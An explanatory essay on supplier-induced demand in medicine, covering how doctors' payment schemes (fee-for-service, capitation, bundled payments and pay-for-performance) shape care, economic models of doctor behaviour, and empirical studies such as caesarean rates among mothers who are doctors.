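# Supplier-induced demand in medicine and the design of payment schemes

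## What is supplier-induced demand, and how are doctors paid?

In health economics, supplier-induced demand, or inducement for short, occurs when a doctor uses influence over a patient to steer her away from the care the doctor believes is best for her, usually toward care that earns the doctor more. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how common this is. The answer matters to governments and insurers because they largely decide how doctors are paid.

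The most studied case is childbirth. Suppose a woman has been in labour for fourteen hours and progress has slowed. Her obstetrician, who earns more for a caesarean section than for a vaginal birth, recommends a caesarean. The advice may be sound, but the woman has no good way to tell. She cannot interpret the baby's heart trace, is unlikely to find a second opinion at that point, and may never have given birth before.

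A woman who has a caesarean may not learn even afterwards whether she needed it. If she and the baby are healthy, she sees the same result whether the operation saved the child or two more hours of labour would have ended in an ordinary birth. Economists call services of this kind credence goods, meaning that the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a customer whose problem has gone away cannot tell whether she got the right treatment or too much. Too little treatment is easier to notice, because the problem is still there. They also distinguish overtreatment from overcharging, which means billing for a more expensive service than the customer received. A woman can tell from her scar that the surgeon operated, but she cannot check whether the operation was necessary.

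In an influential 1963 article, the economist Kenneth Arrow attributed the special features of medical care to uncertainty. Patients cannot test care before they consume it, and they have too few chances to learn from experience with severe illness. They know less than doctors about what a treatment will do, whereas buyers of most goods understand well enough what a product will do for them, even if they know less than its maker about how it is made. Arrow observed that society therefore holds doctors to a stricter standard than salesmen and expects their advice on further treatment to be "completely divorced from self-interest". He doubted that doctors fully met this ideal, but thought it had some influence on their behavior.

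People who reward AI systems for work they cannot fully check have a similar problem, whether they score a model in training or pay a company for its output. They also must choose between rewarding each action and rewarding the final result, and health systems have long experience with both.

### From hospital beds to doctors' advice

Around 1960 the American health researcher Milton Roemer studied a region where one hospital had added many beds, and found that patients soon filled them. The finding became known as Roemer's Law, which holds that hospital beds that are built tend to be used. According to Delamater, Messina and colleagues (2013), in *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?*, Roemer's own intent is open to debate, but most readers take the law to mean that more supply brings more use. Many American states acted on that reading, and at the time of the paper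 35 had programmes that required hospitals to show an unmet need before building or expanding.

Delamater and colleagues' own test used data on about 1.1 million admissions to 169 Michigan hospitals in 2010. After adjusting for age, income, insurance and other factors, they found that people spent more days in hospital where more beds were within reach. This does not establish why the beds fill, since some of the extra patients may have needed a bed all along and gone without. Delamater and colleagues also cite the researcher John Wennberg's suggestion that doctors respond to free beds subliminally, without intending to mislead anyone.

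The Canadian economist Robert Evans (1974) argued in *Supplier-Induced Demand* that the doctor's knowledge, which is greater than the patient's, permits "direct, non-price influence" on demand for the doctor's own services. Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, credits him with the concept. In the textbook model, buyers decide how much they want at each price, and more sellers means a lower price. If sellers also influence what buyers want, and their own finances affect how much they do so, that prediction can fail. When the number of doctors increases, they may recommend more care for each patient, and prices may even rise.

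Evans presented Canadian and American figures consistent with this account, in which doctors initiated more services where there were more doctors. He concluded that governments could not rely on conventional supply-and-demand models to restrain prices or unnecessary care. Doctors may settle where people already want more care, which weakens this kind of evidence. But this objection does not refute his theoretical point, which requires only that doctors can influence demand and that their economic position affects how they do it.

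### What counts as inducement

The standard definition comes from the economist Thomas McGuire's *Physician agency* (2000). As Johnson quotes it, a physician induces demand by influencing it "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient", so the definition depends on what the doctor believes is best for the patient.

A doctor induces demand when she steers a patient towards care that she does not believe is best for the patient, whatever the outcome. Suppose an obstetrician thinks that waiting would be better for a woman but describes the dangers of waiting so vividly that the woman asks for a caesarean, which carries a higher fee. The obstetrician has induced demand, even if the operation happens to prevent an injury that nobody foresaw. A colleague who earns the same fee by recommending a caesarean that she sincerely thinks is safer has not induced demand,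 even if she has misread the situation and the operation does harm. A study can therefore show that patients were harmed without showing that they were misled, and vice versa.

The definition also excludes persuasion that serves the patient. An obstetrician who persuades a frightened woman to have a caesarean she needs has changed her demand, but Johnson counts this among a doctor's responsibilities. Doctors can also disagree without inducing demand. They may have different training or experience, and because a treatment's risks depend partly on who performs it, both may be giving good advice. A doctor with long practice in difficult vaginal births can reasonably recommend one where a less experienced colleague would operate.

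The definition also covers doctors whose motive isn't money, such as one who orders a useless test for fear of a lawsuit. Inducement can also reduce care, as when a doctor talks a patient out of a treatment that would have used up part of the practice's budget.

McGuire distinguished inducement from other ways doctors affect how much care patients get. A doctor can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as ten sessions of treatment or none, or can put more or less effort into each visit. Even a patient who understands what the doctor is doing might have no better option. McGuire kept the term "inducement" for cases where the doctor knows more than the patient and influences the patient's preferences. So if caesareans become more common after their fee rises, that is evidence that treatment responds to pay, but it is not enough to establish that doctors misled patients.

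Other writers use the word more loosely. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, treat overtreatment and supplier-induced demand as the same thing, which occurs when extra treatment costs more than it is worth to the patient. The honest but mistaken obstetrician would count under this definition. Godager and Scott (2023), in *Physician Behavior and Health Outcomes*, refer instead to care that an informed patient would not have demanded. McGuire's definition is the best suited to asking whether doctors betray their patients' trust, but it is hard to apply because researchers cannot observe what the doctor believed.

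### One pregnancy under five payment schemes

A doctor's temptation depends on how much one more service would raise or lower her income, which economists call the marginal incentive. To compare this incentive across payment schemes, suppose that the woman's obstetrician owns her practice and must decide whether to offer an extra check-up late in the pregnancy and whether to perform a caesarean. The check-up would cost the practice $50 in staff time and supplies. The caesarean would cost it $200 more than a vaginal birth because of an assistant and extra aftercare. All the amounts are invented.

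| Scheme | What the obstetrician receives | Effect of one extra check-up | Effect of a caesarean instead of a vaginal birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | $150 per check-up; $2,000 for a vaginal birth or $2,600 for a caesarean | +$100 | +$400 |
| Capitation | $3,000 a year for each enrolled woman | −$50 | −$200 |
| Salary | The same pay every month; her employer bears the costs | $0 | $0 |
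| Bundled payment | $2,800 for the whole pregnancy, birth and aftercare | −$50 | −$200 |
| Pay-for-performance, added to capitation | A further $500 if the mother avoids certain complications | −$40, if the check-up raises the chance of the bonus by 2 percentage points | −$200, if the operation leaves that chance unchanged |

Under **fee-for-service**, the obstetrician receives a set fee for each service, so she gains from every service whose fee exceeds its cost. The $600 gap between the two birth fees is the fee differential, and she keeps $400 of it after the extra $200 in costs. Fee-for-service was the traditional way to pay doctors in most countries, and Arrow noted that the profession had once strongly insisted on it over alternatives such as prepayment.

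Under **capitation**, the practice receives a fixed sum for each enrolled patient per period and keeps whatever it does not spend, so the danger is undertreatment rather than overtreatment. A woman with diabetes who needs eight extra check-ups costs the practice $400 more than a healthy patient but brings in the same $3,000. Godager and Scott point out that unless the payer adjusts the sum for risk, doctors have a reason to favour healthy patients, which is known as patient selection. The practice loses the $3,000 if a patient leaves, but this discourages poor care only to the extent that patients can recognise it.

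With a **salary**, neither decision changes the obstetrician's pay. But she may still have a personal reason to operate, because a caesarean at six o'clock may spare her a night at the hospital with a long labour. Johnson cites studies suggesting that obstetricians sometimes operate for their own convenience. A salary also gives her little incentive to achieve good results, beyond the prospect of promotion or the risk of dismissal.

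A **bundled payment** covers one whole episode of care, and within the episode its incentives match those of capitation. But capitation covers a person for a period of time, so a new problem only adds costs, whereas a new episode brings another bundled payment. An obstetrician has little influence over how many patients become pregnant, but a surgeon who receives a bundled payment for each hip replacement earns another by recommending the operation to somebody who could manage without it. Incentives within an episode also depend on whether the price varies with the treatment. If the insurer in the example paid $500 more for a pregnancy that ended in a caesarean, the operation would again add $300 to the obstetrician's income.

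**Pay-for-performance** ties money to measured quality or results, usually on top of another scheme. In the example, a check-up that raises the chance of a $500 bonus by 2 percentage points is worth $10 on average, which does not cover its $50 cost. The doctor would profit only if the check-up raised the chance by more than 10 points. A payer can also reward a process, such as taking the mother's blood pressure. A $100 bonus for the reading would turn the $50 loss on the check-up into a $50 gain, whether or not the reading helped her. Godager and Scott describe pay-for-performance as the only method with a direct link to better health, but the bonuses are often under 5 percent of a provider's revenue, so the incentives in the underlying scheme can easily outweigh them.

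In the other four schemes, the obstetrician gains or loses the same amount whether the check-up or operation helps the woman, has no effect or harms her, so concern for the patient has to come from something other than the payment.

American maternity care is about to move between two of these schemes. Doctors now mostly bill for it under one "global" code that covers about nine months of care. On 1 January 2027, the American Medical Association, which publishes the billing codes, will replace that system with separate codes for care before labour, management of labour, delivery, and care after the birth. Doctors will then bill for each prenatal visit individually. In the invented figures, the doctor would gain $100 from the extra check-up instead of losing $50.

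Supporters want that change. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Maternity care billing changes begin in 2027 with potential for better transparency* (2026) argues that the bundle offered little financial reason to give more visits to women who needed them. But the new codes will also pay for visits that women do not need. They still distinguish vaginal births from caesareans, so the fees for the two can still differ. Bundled billing may also partly survive. In July 2026 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, sought comments on 15 further codes that would preserve it alongside the new system.

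### Who receives the money, and who pays it

The hypothetical obstetrician owned her practice, so she received every dollar. Many doctors work for a hospital or a large group that receives the payment instead. Godager and Scott complain that most published studies of pay-for-performance don't make clear whether or how the money reaches the doctors. A hospital might earn thousands more from a caesarean while the salaried surgeon earns nothing extra. The hospital could still influence her through targets or promotion, but researchers who looked only at her pay would find no incentive.

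A fixed payment discourages expensive care only when the person choosing the care also bears the expense, but someone else may bear it. The American Medical Association states that, for the new maternity codes, the facility bears the direct practice expenses rather than the doctor. If the hospital absorbed the extra $200 in the example, a caesarean would add the full $600 to the obstetrician's income under fee-for-service and cost her nothing under capitation.

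A patient who pays for her own care has a reason to ask whether she needs an operation, even if she cannot judge the answer. Insurance weakens or removes that reason. For example, Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, finances maternity care for more than four in ten mothers and forbids out-of-pocket charges for pregnancy-related services. The insurer then has a reason to question the bill, but it has no one present during care to observe what the patient needs.

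When the state pays, it can also set the price. Medicare gives each service a weight and multiplies it by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. Blake (2026) reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that this amount will fall from about $33.40 to $32.63 for most doctors in 2027. Before regional adjustments, Medicare would then pay about $326 instead of $334 for a service with a weight of 10, and doctors generally cannot make up the difference by charging Medicare patients more. Such a change affects many doctors at once, for reasons unrelated to any particular patient's condition. That is why, as Johnson notes, most studies of how doctors respond to fees have used Medicare's.

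## Why would a doctor who cares about patients still recommend too much?

Once a patient has had all the care that helps, a little more does hardly any harm and may still earn the doctor a fee. Even a doctor who cares about her patients therefore has a reason to continue if she gives any weight to her income. Thomas McGuire helped develop two economic models of this argument, one in which the doctor values her patients' health alongside profit and another in which she dislikes misleading them.

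### Weighing profit against benefit

Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, wrote soon after Medicare had begun to pay hospitals a fixed amount per admission, according to the diagnosis, instead of reimbursing their costs. In their model a fully insured patient accepts whatever the doctor prescribes. Their doctor weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit, but the reasoning is the same for a doctor who owns her practice. She chooses the number of services that maximises

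profit + *a* × the patient's benefit in dollars.

The weight *a* is the profit a doctor would give up to bring the patient one more dollar of benefit. A doctor with *a* = 0 considers only profit. Ellis and McGuire call a doctor with *a* = 1 a perfect agent, because she values a dollar of benefit to the patient as much as a dollar of profit.

In an invented example, a little more care after *q* services is worth 100 − 10*q* dollars per service to the patient, and each service costs the practice $30. The patient's total benefit peaks at ten services, after which more care harms her, for example through infections or lost time. But the best number for society is seven, where the value of further care has fallen to its $30 cost. Between seven and ten services, an insured patient still gains, but by less than the care costs.

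Now suppose the fee is $50, so the doctor makes a $20 profit on each service. The eleventh service makes the patient $5 worse off, the twelfth $15 and the thirteenth $25. A perfect agent therefore stops at twelve, while a doctor with *a* = 0.5 counts only half of the harm and stops at fourteen. In general, the doctor stops where 20 + *a*(100 − 10*q*) = 0, which gives *q* = 10 + 2/*a*. Even a doctor with *a* = 10 would provide slightly more than ten services. As long as the fee exceeds the cost, a doctor who cares more about the patient stops closer to the patient's optimum but never reaches it.

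Under a fixed payment, every service costs the doctor $30 and earns nothing, so she stops where *a*(100 − 10*q*) = 30. The perfect agent now provides seven services, and the doctor with *a* = 0.5 provides four.

| Payment | Weight *a* | Services | Patient's benefit | Cost of care | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of $50 per service | 1 | 12 | $480 | $360 | $120 |
| Fee of $50 per service | 0.5 | 14 | $420 | $420 | $0 |
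| Fixed payment | 1 | 7 | $455 | $210 | $245 |
| Fixed payment | 0.5 | 4 | $320 | $120 | $200 |
| Fixed payment plus half of costs | 0.5 | 7 | $455 | $210 | $245 |

With *a* = 0.5 and a fee, the doctor provides so much care that its total benefit equals its cost. The fixed payment wastes much less, but it reduces the patient's benefit from $420 to $320. So an insured patient of this doctor would prefer too much care to too little, while whoever pays the premiums would prefer the reverse.

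A fee of $30 would leave no profit, and any doctor with some regard for the patient would provide ten services. Ellis and McGuire use this as an idealised description of the cost-based system that Medicare was abandoning. The patient gets every service that helps her, including three that are worth less than they cost.

### The case for mixed payment

Ellis and McGuire thought that *a* most likely lay between 0 and 1, since hospitals had more power over doctors than patients did. If so, a fixed payment leads to undertreatment. They proposed a smaller fixed payment, with the payer also reimbursing a share *r* of the cost of care. The doctor then stops where *a* times the value of further care equals (1 − *r*) times its cost. She stops at the efficient number of services if *r* equals 1 − *a*, so a doctor who counts half of the patient's benefit should bear half of the cost. In the example,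 she loses $15 on each service instead of $30 and provides seven services (last row of the table).

Mixed payment also reduces how much a practice gains or loses on each patient. A fixed payment covering seven services would be $210, and the mixed equivalent is $105 plus $15 per service. If a sicker patient needs ten services, which cost $300, the practice loses $90 under the fixed payment and $45 under the mix. If a patient with a trivial complaint receives one service, the practice makes $180 under the fixed payment and $90 under the mix. Mixing halves both the incentive to avoid the sick and the incentive to admit people who barely need care.

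However, the payer cannot see *a*. If it reimburses half of the cost, a perfect agent provides 8.5 services, but a doctor with *a* = 0.25 provides only four. Ellis and McGuire suggested inferring *a* from behaviour. In the example, if the cost to the doctor of each service rose by $10, a doctor with *a* = 0.5 would provide two fewer services, whereas a fully informed patient who faced the same increase would want only one fewer. Dividing the patient's response by the doctor's gives *a*. But to use this method, the payer has to know what fully informed patients would choose, and the problem arises because patients are not fully informed.

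The weight doctors give to patients' benefit may also change with the payment scheme. Ellis and McGuire expected that hospitals on fixed payments would compete for "low *a*" doctors, who cost them less, and might drop doctors who put patients first. In *Optimal Contracting with Altruistic Agents*, Gaynor, Mehta and Richards-Shubik used Medicare claims for an expensive dialysis drug to estimate a model in which doctors vary in both altruism and costs, and the government can observe neither. A payer that can't observe these differences has to design one contract for all doctors, and it will suit some better than others.

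### How far from fees?

*Insurance with Multiple Actors* (Abaluck, Sarig and Song, 2026) estimates where Medicare's payments to doctors should lie between reimbursement at cost and a fixed payment. It uses 2014–2018 outpatient records of Medicare patients who had supplementary insurance from an employer, with the bills grouped into episodes of care. The records show what doctors billed but not what the care cost them, so the paper infers those costs from earlier estimates of how spending responds to what patients are charged and to doctors' fees.

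By one estimate, doctors now gain about 1.6 cents of profit for each extra dollar of cost in an episode of care. Medicare tries to set fees at cost, but part of each fee covers rent and other overheads, which do not rise with every service. Doctors can also bill for a more complex visit than their effort warrants. Under a purely fixed payment, a doctor would lose a dollar for each extra dollar of cost.

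Abaluck and colleagues calculated that the best contract lies much closer to the fee end. It would keep average profit at about $38 per episode but pay doctors more for cheap episodes and less for costly ones.

| Cost of the episode to the doctor | Profit now | Profit under the calculated contract |
|---|---|---|
| $44 (a minimal visit) | $29 | $66 |
| $200 | $32 | $37 |
| $400 | $35 | $18 |
| $1,000 | $45 | $2 |
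| $2,000 | $61 | $0 |

The doctor would lose an average of 7 cents per extra dollar up to $1,000. The penalty is steepest between $44 and $200, at about 19 cents. Patients would pay roughly $39 per visit but no percentage of the bill. The researchers estimate that Medicare would save about $213 per episode. The average episode in their sample brings in $637 from all payers.

Such a small penalty is enough because of how doctors compete in this model. In its main version, doctors have no altruism and provide care to attract patients, each of whom brings profit. When patients seldom change doctors, extra care attracts few of them, so a mild penalty outweighs the gain, and a pure fixed payment would lead doctors to cut care far too much. A pure fixed payment would also work poorly under intense competition, because practices with thin margins would turn away expensive patients. Abaluck and colleagues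 conclude that a pure fixed payment is generally best only at intermediate levels of competition.

The reasoning is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but I would not put much weight on the exact figures, since no payer has tried the contract. In 25 alternative versions of the calculation, the present incentive ranged from a gain of 3.5 cents per dollar to a loss of 0.1 cents. The model also assumes that patients know how much each doctor's care would help them when they choose between doctors, but patients often cannot judge this.

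### What a doctor does when her fee falls

McGuire and Pauly (1991) modelled how doctors respond to a change in fees when inducing demand troubles them. Hirth and Chernew (1999) built on this model in *The Physician Labor Market in a Managed Care-Dominated Environment*, describing a psychic cost of recommending services that a fully informed patient would not want. This may be the only limit on how much demand doctors induce. Pauly (1980) argued in *Physician Information and the Consumer's Demand for Care* that if patients believed everything their doctors told them, only the doctors' "moral scrupulousness" would keep demand below the level that maximised their income.

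Leaving aside the doctor's leisure, which the full model includes, she induces demand up to the point where

value to her of an extra dollar × profit per service = discomfort of inducing one more service.

A fee cut changes the left side in two ways. The doctor earns less from each service, so she has less reason to induce it. This substitution effect reduces volume. But she is also poorer, so each extra dollar matters more to her. This income effect increases volume.

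With a single service and logarithmic utility of income, the two effects cancel exactly. Let *m* be the profit per service and *X* the number of services, so the doctor's income is *mX*. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/(*mX*) to her. One more service earns *m* dollars and is therefore worth 1/*X*, which does not depend on the fee. If profit per service halves, an extra dollar becomes twice as valuable but each service earns half as many dollars, so she has no reason to change the number of services she provides.

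More generally, let the value of an extra dollar be 1/(*mX*)^*g*, where a higher *g* means this value rises faster as the doctor becomes poorer. The left side is then *m*^(1 − *g*)/*X*^*g*. If *g* is above 1, cutting *m* raises the left side, and she induces more demand.

Suppose a doctor provides 1,000 services at a fee of $150 and a cost of $50 each, and so earns $100,000. The payer then cuts the fee to $100, halving her profit per service. If every induced service troubles her equally, she responds as follows.

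| Taste for income | Services after the cut | Doctor's income | Payer's bill (previously $150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.5 | 500 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| *g* = 1 (logarithmic) | 1,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| *g* = 2 | 1,414 | about $70,700 | about $141,400 |
| *g* = 10 | 1,866 | about $93,300 | about $186,600 |

With *g* = 2 the doctor makes up part of her loss, and the payer saves much less than it expected. With *g* = 10 the payer spends more than it did before the cut.

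The result changes when the cut affects only a small part of her practice. If an insurer whose patients bring in 10 percent of her income halves her profit on them, she loses 5 percent of her income. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is then worth about 5 percent more to her. Inducing demand among that insurer's patients becomes about 47 percent less rewarding, while inducing it among everyone else becomes about 5 percent more rewarding. As Johnson notes, volume can rise or fall where the fee was cut, but the model clearly predicts a rise in the services that the cut affected less.

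### The target-income hypothesis

At very high values of *g*, the doctor in the example would provide almost 2,000 services and keep her income close to $100,000. This is the target-income hypothesis: doctors aim for a particular income and induce as much demand as they need to reach it. Hirth and Chernew explain that the target might come from doctors' past incomes or from what other professionals earn. McGuire and Pauly showed that this behaviour is one extreme of their model. The other is ordinary profit maximisation, where there are no income effects.

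The hypothesis became popular because it could explain findings that standard theory could not, such as higher prices for surgery in places with more surgeons. Hirth and Chernew also cite Rizzo and Blumenthal, who found that doctors earning less than their target income charged higher prices.

But the target-income hypothesis assumes, oddly, that extra money matters enormously to a doctor just below the target and hardly at all to one just above it. Otherwise, a doctor who could raise her income whenever she liked would have done so before the fee cut. It is also unclear why the target should be at one level rather than another. If it is whatever doctors earned last year, the hypothesis explains why incomes stay the same but not how they reached that level.

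Doctors may also be unable to reach a target income even if they have one. In Hirth and Chernew's model, patients leave doctors they consider too aggressive, so beyond some point further inducement loses more business than it creates. They used this to explain why American doctors' incomes held up for years as patients moved to managed care plans, which monitor doctors and restrict treatment. Fee-for-service doctors could at first treat their remaining patients more intensively, but not indefinitely. In a study Johnson reviews, heart and chest surgeons recouped 70 percent of their loss after one Medicare cut. A strong income effect can produce that kind of partial recovery without a fixed target.

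### Do doctors know that they are biased?

In both models the doctor knows what is best for the patient and knowingly recommends something else. Pauly similarly wrote that doctors would "surrender some accuracy for some amount of money income". The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* quotes this line but expresses doubt that inducement has to involve lying. A doctor who earns more from operating might come to believe that more of her patients need operations.

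*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) tested for this kind of self-deception among paid advisers. Each adviser recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on the recommendation. Advisers who learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it later.

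The timing matters because the commission is the same whenever the adviser learns about it. An adviser who was willing to lie for the money could do so in either case. But once she has privately decided that one investment is better, she can recommend the other only by going against her own judgement. If she learns about the commission first, she can give more weight to whatever favours the investment that pays her, without feeling that she is cheating anyone. In McGuire and Pauly's terms, self-deception makes inducement less uncomfortable, so discomfort does less to limit it.

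Doctors usually know roughly what a treatment pays before they examine the patient, which puts them in the same position as the advisers in the investment experiment who were more often biased. Many of their decisions also leave room for interpretation, such as when an obstetrician reads an ambiguous fetal heart trace. But doctors have professional training and answer to colleagues and courts, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in medicine.

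Self-deception would be hard to detect from treatment records. In the earlier example, the patient's benefit peaks at ten services. A doctor who cares only about her health but overestimates the value of further care by $20 per service would provide twelve, exactly as many as the perfect agent who knowingly trades a little harm for a $50 fee. Both overtreat her equally, but only the doctor who knows better has induced demand. Appeals to put patients first might restrain that doctor, but they wouldn't help one who is already trying to do so and has misjudged what the patient needs.

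## How can inducement be told apart from care that patients need or want?

Researchers cannot measure inducement directly, because they would have to compare the care each patient received with the care her doctor privately thought best, and no record contains that opinion. The diagnosis in the file is a poor substitute, because a surgeon has to write down a reason for operating whatever her motives. Johnson and Rehavi (2013), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, therefore ignored diagnoses such as slow labour when they adjusted for how much each mother needed a caesarean. They add that in many cases nobody can work out the best treatment even afterwards.

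Researchers look for situations in which doctors have more reason to induce demand, or in which patients know enough to resist it. They then have to rule out explanations other than inducement for any difference in treatment.

### Do more surgeons cause more operations?

When more surgeons share the same number of patients, each earns less and may have more reason to recommend surgery. But surgeons also tend to settle where demand is already high. To allow for this, Victor Fuchs (1978) predicted the number of surgeons in each area from features that might attract them but should not affect anyone's need for surgery, such as hotel receipts. He then compared the number of operations with the predicted number of surgeons. According to Johnson, he found that 10 percent more surgeons meant about 3 percent more operations. Cromwell and Mitchell (1986) used a similar method with more data and smaller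 areas, and found 1.3 percent more elective surgery for the same increase in surgeons. Rossiter and Wilensky found even smaller effects on the use of care.

The method fails if whatever attracts surgeons also raises demand. People in pleasant cities may have better insurance, for example. More surgeons can also mean shorter waits, so that patients who already wanted an operation get one. Another problem is that patients travel, as Wilensky and Rossiter (1983) point out in *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care*. If surgeons in a county of 100,000 people perform 8,000 operations, 2,000 of them on visitors, the county seems to have 80 operations per 1,000 residents when the true figure is 60.

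Wilensky and Rossiter avoided some of these problems by using a survey of 14,000 American households, which asked who had arranged each visit to a doctor. Doctors had arranged about 39 percent of visits outside hospital in 1977. They arranged more of these visits where there were more doctors per head. But once the researchers took account of each person's insurance, the number of doctors had no significant effect on the chance of surgery. They concluded that any inducement was small. Even the extra visits are weak evidence of inducement, because patients may need the follow-up appointments their doctors book.

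David Dranove and Paul Wehner (1994) tested Cromwell and Mitchell's method by applying a similar approach to childbirth. The results implied that more obstetricians cause more births. Obstetricians can influence how a woman gives birth, but hardly whether she becomes pregnant. More likely, they practise where many people are having children, and the statistical adjustments failed to remove this effect. Since the method can produce a positive result where inducement is practically impossible, its positive results for surgery are not good evidence of inducement, though surgeons may still induce demand.

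### Why a response to fees is not enough

Researchers then looked for events that changed doctors' finances without changing their patients. Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings used the fall in American birth rates in the 1970s, and others used cuts in Medicare fees. Studying such events largely avoids the problem that doctors may choose to settle where demand for care is already high, but it doesn't establish whether doctors misled patients.

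A shift towards services whose relative fee has risen does not settle whether providers induced demand, because the take-it-or-leave-it offers McGuire describes can produce the same shift without deception. For example, if an insurer cuts the fee for an hour of physiotherapy but not for half an hour, a clinic may replace each long session with two short ones. Its patients may understand exactly why and still accept because no other clinic nearby is better.

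A doctor's response to a fall in her income is more informative. If patients are fully informed, a doctor who simply maximises profit already provides the most profitable care they will accept, so becoming poorer gives her no reason to change. The income effect does give a reason to a doctor who has been holding back out of conscience. But this test can also miss inducement, because a doctor whose desire for money does not depend on her income may mislead patients just as often after the loss as before.

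### What doctors choose for themselves

Doctors should be hard to mislead about medicine, so if surgeons talk ordinary patients into needless operations, doctors and their families should have fewer operations than other people. John Bunker and Byron Brown (1974) compared doctors and their families with the families of lawyers, businessmen and ministers in the same county, and found that the doctors' families had as many operations or more. They concluded that doctors must want more medical care for reasons the data did not capture.

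Gianfranco Domenighetti and colleagues (1993) found the opposite in Switzerland. In their survey, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have had one of seven major operations. Both results are hard to interpret because doctors may also differ from other people in their health, in what they pay for care and in how much they trust surgery.

Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011), in *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, removed such differences by sending fake patients to doctors in China, where doctors had a financial incentive to prescribe medicines. Some of the fake patients made a remark showing that they knew when antibiotics were appropriate. According to Johnson, doctors prescribed 25 percent more often to those who did not make the remark. But a doctor might take the remark to mean that the patient did not want antibiotics, and respect that wish.

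In a follow-up experiment, Currie, Lin and Meng separately varied the doctor's financial incentive and the doctor's beliefs about what the patient wanted. Prescriptions fell when they removed the incentive, and they concluded that money was the main cause of overprescribing and that neither patients' demands nor doctors' sincere faith in antibiotics could explain it. A doctor who sincerely thinks a patient needs antibiotics should prescribe them whether or not she profits. This argument against sincere faith is strong unless the profit had already influenced what she thought, as commissions seem to have done for the investment advisers in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment.

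### Doctors as mothers

Johnson and Rehavi compared doctors who gave birth with other mothers. A contractor matched mothers' names in California's birth records for 1996–2005 with the state's list of licensed doctors. The researchers focused on first births of single babies in families where at least one parent had a college degree. There were about 583,000 such births, including 3,296 to doctors. They adjusted for the mother's age, education and medical risks, the baby's weight and other factors.

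In hospitals where a caesarean usually paid more than a vaginal birth, doctors who gave birth were 7 percent less likely than comparable mothers to have a caesarean. In Texas the gap was 8 percent. In California the whole gap came from caesareans after labour had begun, which were 11 percent less common among doctors. Doctors were just as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, so a general dislike of surgery does not explain the difference. It arose in the delivery room, where a woman has little time to find information and the guidelines are often vague.

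Most of the gap in caesareans between doctors and other mothers came from obstetricians treating doctors differently, rather than from any knowledge doctors had of which hospitals and obstetricians to choose. Comparing mothers within the same hospital reduced the California gap in caesareans during labour by only a fifth. In Texas, comparing mothers with the same obstetrician reduced the overall gap by 18 percent. Johnson and Rehavi summarise the results as almost 10 percent fewer caesareans for doctors, with only a quarter of the difference due to the choice of hospital or obstetrician.

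The researchers could also compare hospitals with different incentives. About 15 percent of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), here an insurer that ran its own hospitals and paid their doctors a salary. Neither the obstetrician nor the hospital profited from a caesarean there, and the hospital had a reason to avoid the extra cost. The unadjusted caesarean rates were as follows.

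| Share of births by caesarean | Mothers who were doctors | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals not owned by the HMO | 27.6% of 2,775 births | 29.2% of 494,589 births |
| HMO-owned hospitals | 31.1% of 521 births | 26.1% of 85,241 births |

After adjustment for risk, mothers who were not doctors were about 5 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had about the same adjusted rate in both. Their medical knowledge seems to have protected them from having too many caesareans where surgery was profitable and too few where it cost the hospital money. But the evidence on too few caesareans comes from only 521 births, and chance alone could move a rate based on so few by about 4 points in either direction. The HMO may also have discouraged caesareans in ways unrelated to how it paid doctors.

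The doctors did not seem to be taking greater risks to avoid surgery. Outside the HMO's hospitals they had fewer serious tears and infections than other mothers, and their babies were less likely to need a breathing tube. Better care at home after the birth may explain some of the difference in infections, but it could hardly explain the difference in tears. In the HMO's hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had more serious tears and more heavy bleeding than similar mothers elsewhere, so the HMO's lower caesarean rate may have harmed some of them.

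Doctors might also want to avoid a long recovery because they lose income when away from work, but this explains the gap less well. Lawyers also bill for their time, yet they had more caesareans than other educated women, and self-employed women did not have fewer. The contractor's matching was also imprecise, with an average match probability of only 0.63, so some of the supposed doctors were probably other women. This would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

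Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out professional courtesy. Obstetricians may take more trouble over a colleague because they identify with her, rather than because she would notice poor advice. In Texas, however, the wives of male doctors had caesareans about as often as other women. This counts somewhat against that explanation, since one might expect courtesy towards a colleague to extend to his wife.

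This is close to direct evidence of inducement if inducement means care that an informed patient would not have demanded, as Godager and Scott define it. It is less conclusive under McGuire's definition. Suppose an obstetrician sincerely prefers to operate early in a slow labour. One patient, herself a doctor, questions the plan and gets two more hours, while another agrees at once. Doctors and other patients would then have different caesarean rates, even though the obstetrician gave both her honest opinion. The contrast with the HMO's hospitals makes it more likely that money played a part, but pay could have influenced treatment by shaping what obstetricians believed.

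### How far can a biased doctor go?

Patients without medical training can still be suspicious of a doctor's advice. Xiang's *Physicians as Persuaders* (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2026) models medical advice as strategic persuasion. In the model, the patient knows that the doctor earns more from surgery and follows the doctor's advice only if surgery still seems worthwhile on average.

In an invented example, surgery costs each patient $700 more than drugs. Its extra benefit varies among patients from $0 to $1,000, with every value equally common, and only the surgeon can tell how much a particular patient would gain. If 100 patients were fully informed, the 30 who would gain more than $700 would choose surgery. If the surgeon recommended it to all 100, they would learn nothing from her advice, so they would expect the average benefit of $500 and refuse.

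But the surgeon can recommend surgery to everyone who would gain more than $400. The average benefit in this group is $700, just enough for them to agree. Sixty patients have surgery, and 30 of them would have declined if they had known what she knew. A surgeon who cares enough about her patients will stop before she reaches this limit.

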